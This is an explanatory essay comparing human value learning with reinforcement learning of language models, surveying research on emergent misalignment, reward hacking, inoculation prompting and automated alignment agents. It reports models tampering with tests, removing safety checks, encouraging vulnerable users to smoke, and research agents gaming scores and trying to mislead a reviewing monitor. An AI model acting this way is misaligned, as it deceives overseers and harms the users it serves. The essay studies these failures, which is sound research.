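When something a child does brings a reward, the child's brain strengthens the tendency that led to it. Reinforcement learning does something similar to a language model. Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer admits it 10 per cent of the time and bluffs otherwise. Call the chance of an admission p. In the simplest method, rewarding an admission changes the model's log-odds of admitting ignorance, which are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), by

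learning rate × (reward − usual reward) × (1 − p)

With a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 and a usual reward of 0, one rewarded admission raises p from 10 to 21 per cent, a second to 37 per cent and a third to 53 per cent. In a real network the same weights affect many answers, so rewarding an admission about chemistry also makes admissions about history more likely. Once the habit extends across subjects in this way, it begins to look like a value.

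A learner can't be rewarded for an act it never tries. If a model would cheat in one answer in a million, training on 10,000 answers has about a 1 per cent chance of strengthening the cheating. Pope's explanation of the taste for ice cream relies on this, and he concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions. He adds that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

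As with the red doors, even a well-aimed reward doesn't determine which tendency it strengthens. A child whose parents praise her for telling the truth might come to value any of several things she can represent, such as honesty, her parents' approval or not getting caught. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

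### Reasons for hope

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect even very capable trained agents to pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer that was rewarded in training for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. He thinks reward changes an agent's tendencies whether or not the agent wants reward or even knows about it.

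People seem to fit this description fairly well. Nearly all parents would refuse a drug that made them feel their children were thriving while the children went hungry. As another example, Pope says the brain constantly trains itself to predict what its eyes will see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make that easier. He later admitted that this was overstated, since some rewards depend on the brain's own activity and people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. But he still thinks people rarely care much about prediction for its own sake.

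In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly based on its rewards. One critic objects that this leaves out both humans and language models, and cites reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, as proof that language models do optimise reward. The objection is overstated, because developers widely use policy-gradient methods on language models, and Turner's account also predicts reward hacking whenever earlier hacks have been rewarded. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to offer a trained model a way to get reward that had never worked in training, and see whether it abandoned the task to use it.

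Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offered a different reason for hope in 2024. He argued that learners acquire values early and from plentiful data. A child knows a good deal about fairness before she can do anyone serious harm. Language models likewise train on text about human values before their reward training starts, as Pope points out. Some people who share this view hope to use synthetic text to shape a model's values before it can deceive.

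*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* replies that competence generalises further than good behaviour, as Yudkowsky and Soares also expect, and attributes this to training's bias towards simple solutions. On this view, the main danger isn't that an AI will misunderstand what its supervisors want.

An experiment also counts against the simplest version of Millidge's idea. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training in how to behave. Training on "aligned" documents improved the model's behaviour on tests close to those documents. But in more realistic chat and agent tests, the model did about as well as one trained on "misaligned" documents. This suggests that exposure to good values is not enough by itself, though OpenAI describes the results as early and thinks other kinds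 of midtraining might work better.

### Addiction and drift

An addictive drug acts directly on the reward circuitry, so the brain strengthens drug-taking even when it does the person no good. Some addicts put the drug ahead of children they sincerely love. As Turner would say, their love was a real value and not a disguised wish for reward, but it didn't prevent further learning from creating a stronger desire. Many people foresee this and refuse to try the drug, which supports Turner's view, because a pure reward-seeker would try it. These people can protect their present values because they have some control over what they learn from. A model in training has much less control, since developers choose its tasks and rewards.

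Byrnes thinks whole cultures drift in a similar way, towards stronger stimulation of innate drives. Cooks make richer food and designers make games that are harder to stop playing, much as the learner in the earlier example moved from honey to sweetener. This can happen without anyone being an addict. If an AI system kept learning from a fixed reward function while gaining more power over its surroundings, we might expect it to drift in the same way.

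Byrnes also thinks human kindness depends on innate social drives that AIs lack. If he's right, we can learn little about how an AI would turn out from how a child comes to love her family. However, language models learn from the writing of people who have those drives, so a model might pick up kind habits from that writing. Experiments can show how well such habits persist when training starts to reward something else.

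### Narrow lessons that spread

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, then trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. When a user asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

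The researchers then trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, without showing it any bad answers. They rewarded it only when its own answers were inaccurate, and it too became more broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training strengthened something the model had already learned. In GPT-4o they found a pattern of activation that they call a "toxic persona", which is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

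A mechanic whose boss pays him to give bad advice may become less honest in general, but we wouldn't expect him to start recommending bank robbery. Pope's rule that learners tend to do things similar to what they were rewarded for still holds for the models, but we can't use it to predict what a model will treat as similar.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a way to measure similarity before any harmful training, by recording a model's activations on the training questions and on 822 other prompts. The closer a prompt's activations were to the average for the training questions, the more evil the model's answer tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. This figure is somewhat inflated because they reported each network's best-performing layer,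 though they found the same trend across many layers. The AI judge that scored the answers also agreed only moderately with human ratings.

The format of the training data also mattered. Models trained on the same content written as code instead of advice became misaligned only about half as often, on average. It would be very surprising if a person's character depended on whether she gave bad medical advice in prose or in code.

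Li and colleagues reject the idea that the models switch to an evil persona. When they instead prompted a model to play such a character, how evil its answers were didn't depend on how close the question was to the training data. This rules out a complete switch, but training could still strengthen a character the model already knows, which then appears mostly in answers to questions like those in training.

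Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the spread also follows a regular pattern. They trained five models on unsafe medical advice, among other things, and compared how often each gave unsafe answers inside and outside the training subject. On a suitable scale, the results for all the models fell close to one line, so a model's rate of unsafe medical advice largely predicted its rate of unsafe DIY advice. The prediction was weaker for models not used to fit the line, typically explaining about two-thirds of the variation.

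Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening the original lesson. Changing which layers could learn was more effective. The slope of the line from medical to DIY advice was 0.37 when only the last three layers could change, compared with 0.63 when only the first three could. Developers may therefore be able to teach a model a narrow behaviour with fewer side effects by choosing which layers learn, an option parents don't have with a child's brain.

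Earlier training can also affect how widely lessons spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that training a model on one task without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers put before a conversation) made later lessons spread more widely, even when developers taught them under particular system prompts.

Developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, to score another model's answers, and this training can also go wrong. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that a narrow preference for harm spread more in reward models than in language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs of answers. A developer who followed Pope's advice could still unknowingly reward bad actions if the reward model had already learned to favor them.

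### What models learn from successful cheating

Few developers would deliberately train a model to give bad advice, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. The version with a weak grader, which didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests, was cheating about 80 per cent of the time by the end of training. The version with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

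Both versions scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment. But the cheating version was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. This is closer to what we would expect from a person, since a student who gets away with cheating may become less truthful in other ways without becoming malicious.

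MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in the environments that Anthropic uses to train its models. According to Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the hacking led to general misalignment, both on safety tests and in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent. More varied safety training reduced the misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, which changes how the training prompt describes the bad behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that MacDiarmid's study used closed models and gave limited details of their training, so other researchers can't easily check how far the findings apply.

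Two other groups published tests of inoculation prompting in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) rewrote training prompts to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. In four settings, models trained this way picked up less of the behaviour and kept most of the useful skills.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, first trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then trained models on insecure code and on reward hacking with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without the instruction, these models were much less misaligned than models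 trained on the same data in the usual way. In the insecure-code tests, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault did not help.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. The earlier formula shows how this could work, since learning from examples also involves the factor 1 − p. If the instruction raises the chance of a hack from 10 to 90 per cent, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so each example changes the model's log-odds only a ninth as much. But a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out wider misbehaviour in an inoculated model.

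What people learn from a reward also depends partly on the context in which they earned it. Actors win applause for playing murderers, but this doesn't usually make them more violent. Pope's advice not to reward bad actions is therefore sensible but incomplete.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Rewards based on users' satisfaction can teach a model to exploit the people it is supposed to help. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on conversations with simulated users. Half the users were easy to exploit and tended to reward answers that pleased them in the short term. In one conversation, an aspiring fashion model asked whether she should take up smoking to stay thin, and the AI encouraged her. A safe answer could also have earned a high reward if it were kind and personal enough.

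| Setting | Harmful behaviour | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | Encouraging a bad habit the user already has | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging a harmful act the user hasn't tried | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's ideology | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less than smaller models did when acting as life coaches, but more in the other two settings. Most existing safety tests failed to predict which models would become harmful. The runs were short and another language model played the users, so the exact correlations may not carry over to real products. Still, the effect of size reversed between settings, which makes it hard to believe that more capable models will simply learn either better or worse values from the same rewards.

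The study also supports the earlier point about acts that a learner never tries. Its training method strengthened only answers that the model produced, so a model that rarely gave harmful answers at the start gave users few to reward. Eshuijs and colleagues regard this as a natural safety buffer. People who grow up never considering theft have a similar buffer, though it doesn't help much once someone shows them how to steal.

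### Good habits spread too

The hopeful reading predicts that good lessons will spread as bad ones do. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations that called for honesty, fairness, caution and other good traits, and used them for 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning. A second model got the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour that were independent of this training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

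A narrower experiment provides stronger evidence. The 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations in which the model practised good behaviour, and the researchers tested it on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, which is a large improvement but still leaves a lot of cheating.

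Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by teaching the models to give unsafe medical answers. The model with the better earlier training worsened less than the other. But OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the researchers say further work is needed to find out why that model was more resistant.

OpenAI's midtraining experiment had far less success with documents than this one had with rewards. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but their results are consistent with the idea that a learner acquires values more reliably by acting on them than by reading about them.

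### Where human learning is a poor guide

A person who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 146 million words, while developers train language models on trillions. The extra data may give a model a fuller picture of what people value. It also contains a huge number of villains, cheats and satirists, and the experiments with bad advice suggest that a little further training can make the model act like them.

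How language models use that data matters even more than the amount. A model first learns to continue text by any author, and developers then train it to behave like one helpful assistant. A child also hears many voices, but she doesn't start by learning to speak as all of them. We would not have predicted from ordinary childhoods that a model trained on bad car maintenance advice would become broadly malicious, or that calling it evil in a prompt beforehand would prevent this.

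Human rewards also depend on the state of the body. Suppose a hungry person's first four plates of food would give her 10, 6, 2 and −2 units of reward, so she stops after the third. A grader that gives a model one point for every passed test gives as much for the hundredth as for the first. Some human moderation may come from the decline in reward as a need is met rather than from learning, in which case a system with an ordinary reward function would lack it. Addictive drugs are dangerous partly because they get around this decline.

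The body's rewards are also harder to tamper with than an AI's. Apart from taking drugs, people have few ways to manipulate their reward circuitry directly, and infants have none. A model trained to write code may be able, from the first day of training, to edit the tests that determine its reward.

Finally, children grow up among others of roughly their own strength. If a child grabs a toy, another child may grab it back, and if she lies too often, her friends stop believing her. She learns to be fair partly because she needs people who can refuse to play with her. A language model's graders can lower its score, but they aren't its equals, and a much more capable system might one day have little need of anyone's cooperation. Growing up among equals doesn't reliably keep people fair either, since many tyrants had playmates as children and behaved very differently once nobody could refuse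 them.

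## If developers occupy evolution's place, will the rewards they choose give them what they want?

Developers choose a model's rewards, much as evolution built the circuits that produce a child's rewards. Like evolution, developers can't directly install the result they want. They set the rewards, and the result depends on what the model learns from them. In the standard comparison, the possible mismatch is between the training objective and the goals that training produces. In the outer-loop comparison, a mismatch can arise earlier, between what developers select for and what they reward.

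### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied this gap by having a program search for rewards. They kept an agent's reward separate from its fitness. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life, which the agent never sees. Reward is the signal it learns from at each step. The best reward function is whichever one leads to the highest fitness on average:

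best reward = the r that maximises the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r in E)

The average is over many environments E. This is the earlier formula for evolution, with the genome reduced to a choice of rewards.

In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, divided by barriers into four connected rooms. One corner held food and another water, and the corners varied from life to life. The agent gained one unit of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal relieved hunger for a single step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step.

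Each candidate reward function gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, and this one produced the fittest agents:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The obvious alternative is to reward exactly what fitness counts, giving the agent one value when it is not hungry and another when it is. Many candidate rewards did better than the best reward of this kind, and all of them gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty.

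This is probably because the benefit of drinking is hard to discover. An agent rewarded only for eating has to drink, reach the food and eat before thirst returns. The food is at least five moves away, so even an agent that walks straight there has only about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of arriving without thirst. One that wanders at random will rarely manage it. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. This helps because the agents' lives are short. Given unlimited experience, their learning method (Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation) would settle on the best behaviour for either reward.

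The penalty also had to be the right size. Fitness peaked when thirst reduced a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, the difference between the two numbers in the table's top row. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so with that penalty it is worth about 0.4, slightly less than a meal. If the penalty were ten times as large, a drink would be worth about eight meals. Agents with large penalties were seldom thirsty, but they didn't eat often enough.

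In another experiment, food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open than when it was closed. Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which looks like play. They had therefore learned to open boxes by the time food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

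So the outer loop's best solution can be a learner that is rewarded for something other than fitness. This may partly explain why humans are indifferent to genetic fitness, since a hungry child learns faster from the taste of food than she could from a count of her descendants. But the reward is best only for the environments used in the search. If food never appeared in the boxes, an agent rewarded for opening them would keep opening them all its life.

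Singh and colleagues credit Ackley and Littman (1991) with early work close to their own aims. Ackley and Littman directly evolved secondary rewards, which are events that become rewarding because they predict a built-in reward. Later researchers used an evolutionary program to search for rewards in the hungry-thirsty world, with promising early results. The 2025 search for learning rules by Oh and colleagues is a more distant successor, because it changed how agents learn from rewards but kept the rewards the games provided.

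The experiments suggest that rewarding only the final aim may work badly, so developers have good reason to reward intermediate steps too. Singh and colleagues could do this safely because they had an exact measure of fitness and could run thousands of whole lives for comparison. Developers of a general AI have no such measure of what they want, and they can't try out its whole future in advance.

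### The story of Ev

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much in detail. He therefore replaces it with Ev, the imaginary designer mentioned earlier, who faces this problem when she makes people the way programmers will make AI. Ev works 100,000 years ago and wants each person to pass on about as many genes as circumstances allow. She gives people a powerful learning algorithm and chooses their rewards carefully, so that injury hurts and sugar tastes good, especially when they are hungry. She tests groups of people in Africa, adjusts the design and leaves.

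When Ev returns in 2025, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. She gave people a drive for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but some now stay indoors and explore video game landscapes instead.

Ev's tests were accurate for the conditions she tested, where hunger and other drives made people behave much as a desire for genetic fitness would have. The lack of that desire mattered more as people gained the power to change how they lived. Byrnes points out that if people wanted genetic fitness now, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

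He thinks it's pointless to ask whether Ev would be pleased. She may have wanted copies of human DNA in particular, or of any molecule that does the same job. Either wish would have led to the same design. If people one day replace their DNA with something more durable, the first Ev would see a disaster and the second a success. Real developers may likewise find that they never decided what they wanted in situations they hadn't thought of.

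Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and she checks on each species after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or a new competitor. Occasionally a species changes its own conditions. For example, a burrowing animal may slowly alter the soil. People changed their conditions far faster than any other species she had made, because each new idea gave them options that led to more ideas.

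In the earlier example of honey and sweetener, the sweetener simply arrived, but real people invented sweeteners because they already liked sweet things. When learners create their own environment, their rewards influence what they put in it, so it is especially likely to contain things that trigger those rewards without serving the designer's purpose. A developer who tests a system in randomly varied environments could miss this.

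The story retells human history, so it isn't additional evidence. It spans thousands of generations, each of which starts learning afresh with the old rewards, so it is a better model of AI systems that keep learning for years or train their own successors than of a chatbot with fixed weights. Byrnes likewise compares the change he fears to how a person's values shift over decades, not while answering one question.

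### Can developers do better than Ev?

Pope objects to putting programmers in evolution's place because they choose rewards for quite different reasons. This is a strong objection to using evolution's record to estimate how often programmers will choose badly. It doesn't affect the results on thirst, which depend on the learner's limits and would be the same whoever chose the reward. Byrnes's story also avoids part of the objection by giving Ev a programmer's reasons, though this means her mistakes are ones he imagined.

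Some readers will think Ev should have foreseen many of the surprises. Byrnes hopes programmers will do better, but he expects some to be careless. He says Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, keeps proposing drives that would obviously make an AI callous and hungry for power. He also warns that Ev's mistakes look obvious partly because we know what happened. An AI that can invent technologies will have options its designers never considered.

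A stronger objection is that Ev left, whereas developers can stay and correct the AI. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so developers need to notice bad behaviour, choose a correction and apply it. Belrose and Pope, who have written together on controlling AI, think AI is unusually well suited to this because it is a "white box", which means developers can read every weight and training can change the weights directly. Parents and employers have to rely on incentives instead. Developers can also run many controlled experiments on a model, which nobody can do with a person.

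In the sweetener example, a developer could correct the reward while the learner is still learning, whereas evolution would have needed generations to change it. The continuing learner switched from honey to sweetener after five helpings. If a developer cuts the sweetener's reward to zero after two helpings, when the learner estimates that reward at 0.54 against 1 for honey, the learner never switches. Even if the developer acts only after 20 helpings, when the estimate has reached 1.48, two unrewarded helpings bring it down to 0.95 and the learner goes back to honey.

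In this example, the problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it, and the learner does nothing to hide it. Problems are harder to notice in a large network. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to Pope and Belrose, accepts that having the weights is a reason for hope, but stresses that this is far from understanding them and that research on understanding them is advancing slowly.

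Byrnes similarly argues in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite it. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to remove every secret desire, when that system helped produce people's desires. Her question is fair, but developers still have a problem, because reward doesn't correct a desire that never affects what a model does in training. The same is true of the slightly wrong goals that Yudkowsky describes. Developers would have to find the desire some other way, such as by examining the model's activations.

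Byrnes favours testing AIs before release but doesn't think it can give high confidence. He notes that he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet is still radically uncertain what humanity will be like in the distant future. An AI that ran a company would have to keep figuring things out in areas its testers hadn't foreseen, and each discovery could change what it was able to do.

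Byrnes considers supervision during use the more important objection, because Ev provided none for 100,000 years. If people check an AI's work at nearly every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears. People have largely used language models this way. But Byrnes expects AIs that can generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without help, and he doubts people will stay involved in every step once such systems exist. He also thinks this undermines some plans to have AI do safety research. Tools might make human researchers 50 per cent more productive, but he argues a tenfold gain would require the same systems whose safety is in question.

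Unlike Ev, developers may be able to make a concept that a model has already learned into its goal. A commenter adds that language models learn from case law, philosophy and millions of personal stories, which describe what humans want in far more detail than a few drives for food and comfort described what Ev wanted. Byrnes still leans towards pessimism, because the goal would have to survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world. He acknowledges that history offers no precedent, since Ev never tried this method. The human case is therefore not evidence that the method would fail.

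He also mentions an approach that would require less control over the outcome. Developers could give AIs social and moral drives somewhat like ours and then accept whatever the AIs come to value after learning and reflection, as people usually do with the next generation. He doesn't think current training would produce such drives by default.

### An outer loop that searches for good behaviour

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models such as Gemma-2-2B. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents could choose the training objective and the data, so they worked at the level of Ev's design, with gradient descent as the inner loop.

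For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours:

1. Read the survey and the results so far, and propose a method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
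5. Receive a score from a separate program and share the result with the other agents.

The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the training had covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's honesty score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, training had closed half the gap to 1. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would get 30 per cent, rather than the ordinary average of 50, so agents gained little by raising the score on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

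The design shows where the gap between aim and reward can open.

| | What the designer wants | What the outer loop scores | What the learner learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry-thirsty agents | Steps without hunger | Steps without hunger | Rewards for states of hunger and thirst |
| Ev's people | Genetic fitness, wherever people end up | Behaviour in ancient Africa | Pain, sweetness and other innate rewards |
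| Chen and colleagues' models | Good behaviour in general | Several benchmarks for one fault | The data and objective that an agent chose |

Only in the grid world did the outer loop score exactly what the designer wanted.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied the leading methods that did best on those unseen benchmarks to models up to 4.7 times larger, where the methods still worked. These methods also did better than no training in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents, acting as the outer loop, had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise in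 this way, much as the story of Ev would suggest.

Other comparisons in the study show that benchmark scores only loosely track behaviour elsewhere. In two extra searches, agents could use only methods that a judge considered novel. The resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones. But in the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, while the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

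The agents also competed with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea for all seven faults the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals 20 per cent. Those figures compare the winners of long searches with the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the highest of about 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

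The agents sometimes pursued higher scores in ways that defeated the purpose of scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten such attempts will score about three points above the method's true average. Other agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which often made their intentions plain. Anthropic warns that the reasoning of future models might not do so.

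In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. It used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The early version had already had some training in good behaviour. The search had also optimised for the same Petri score that Chen and colleagues used for this comparison, so the result is weaker evidence than the improvements on unseen benchmarks.

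Earlier projects had automated similar work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias, among other faults. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Together with the August results, these projects count against a broad reading of Byrnes's claim that AI can only assist safety researchers until more dangerous systems exist. But in Chen and colleagues' study, people had already chosen the faults and provided ways to measure them. The agents supplied ideas and built on one another's results, and benchmark scores mostly determined which ideas were kept.

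Much of safety research has no such benchmarks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on tasks that are hard to check could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next system safe. This could happen even if no AI was trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They first released their report as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

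They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and none of the small models had years to change its surroundings. They expect some faults to appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and testing for those faults would slow the search. Five agents can make at most 480 attempts in 48 hours if each attempt involves 30 minutes of training, but only five if each attempt takes two days.
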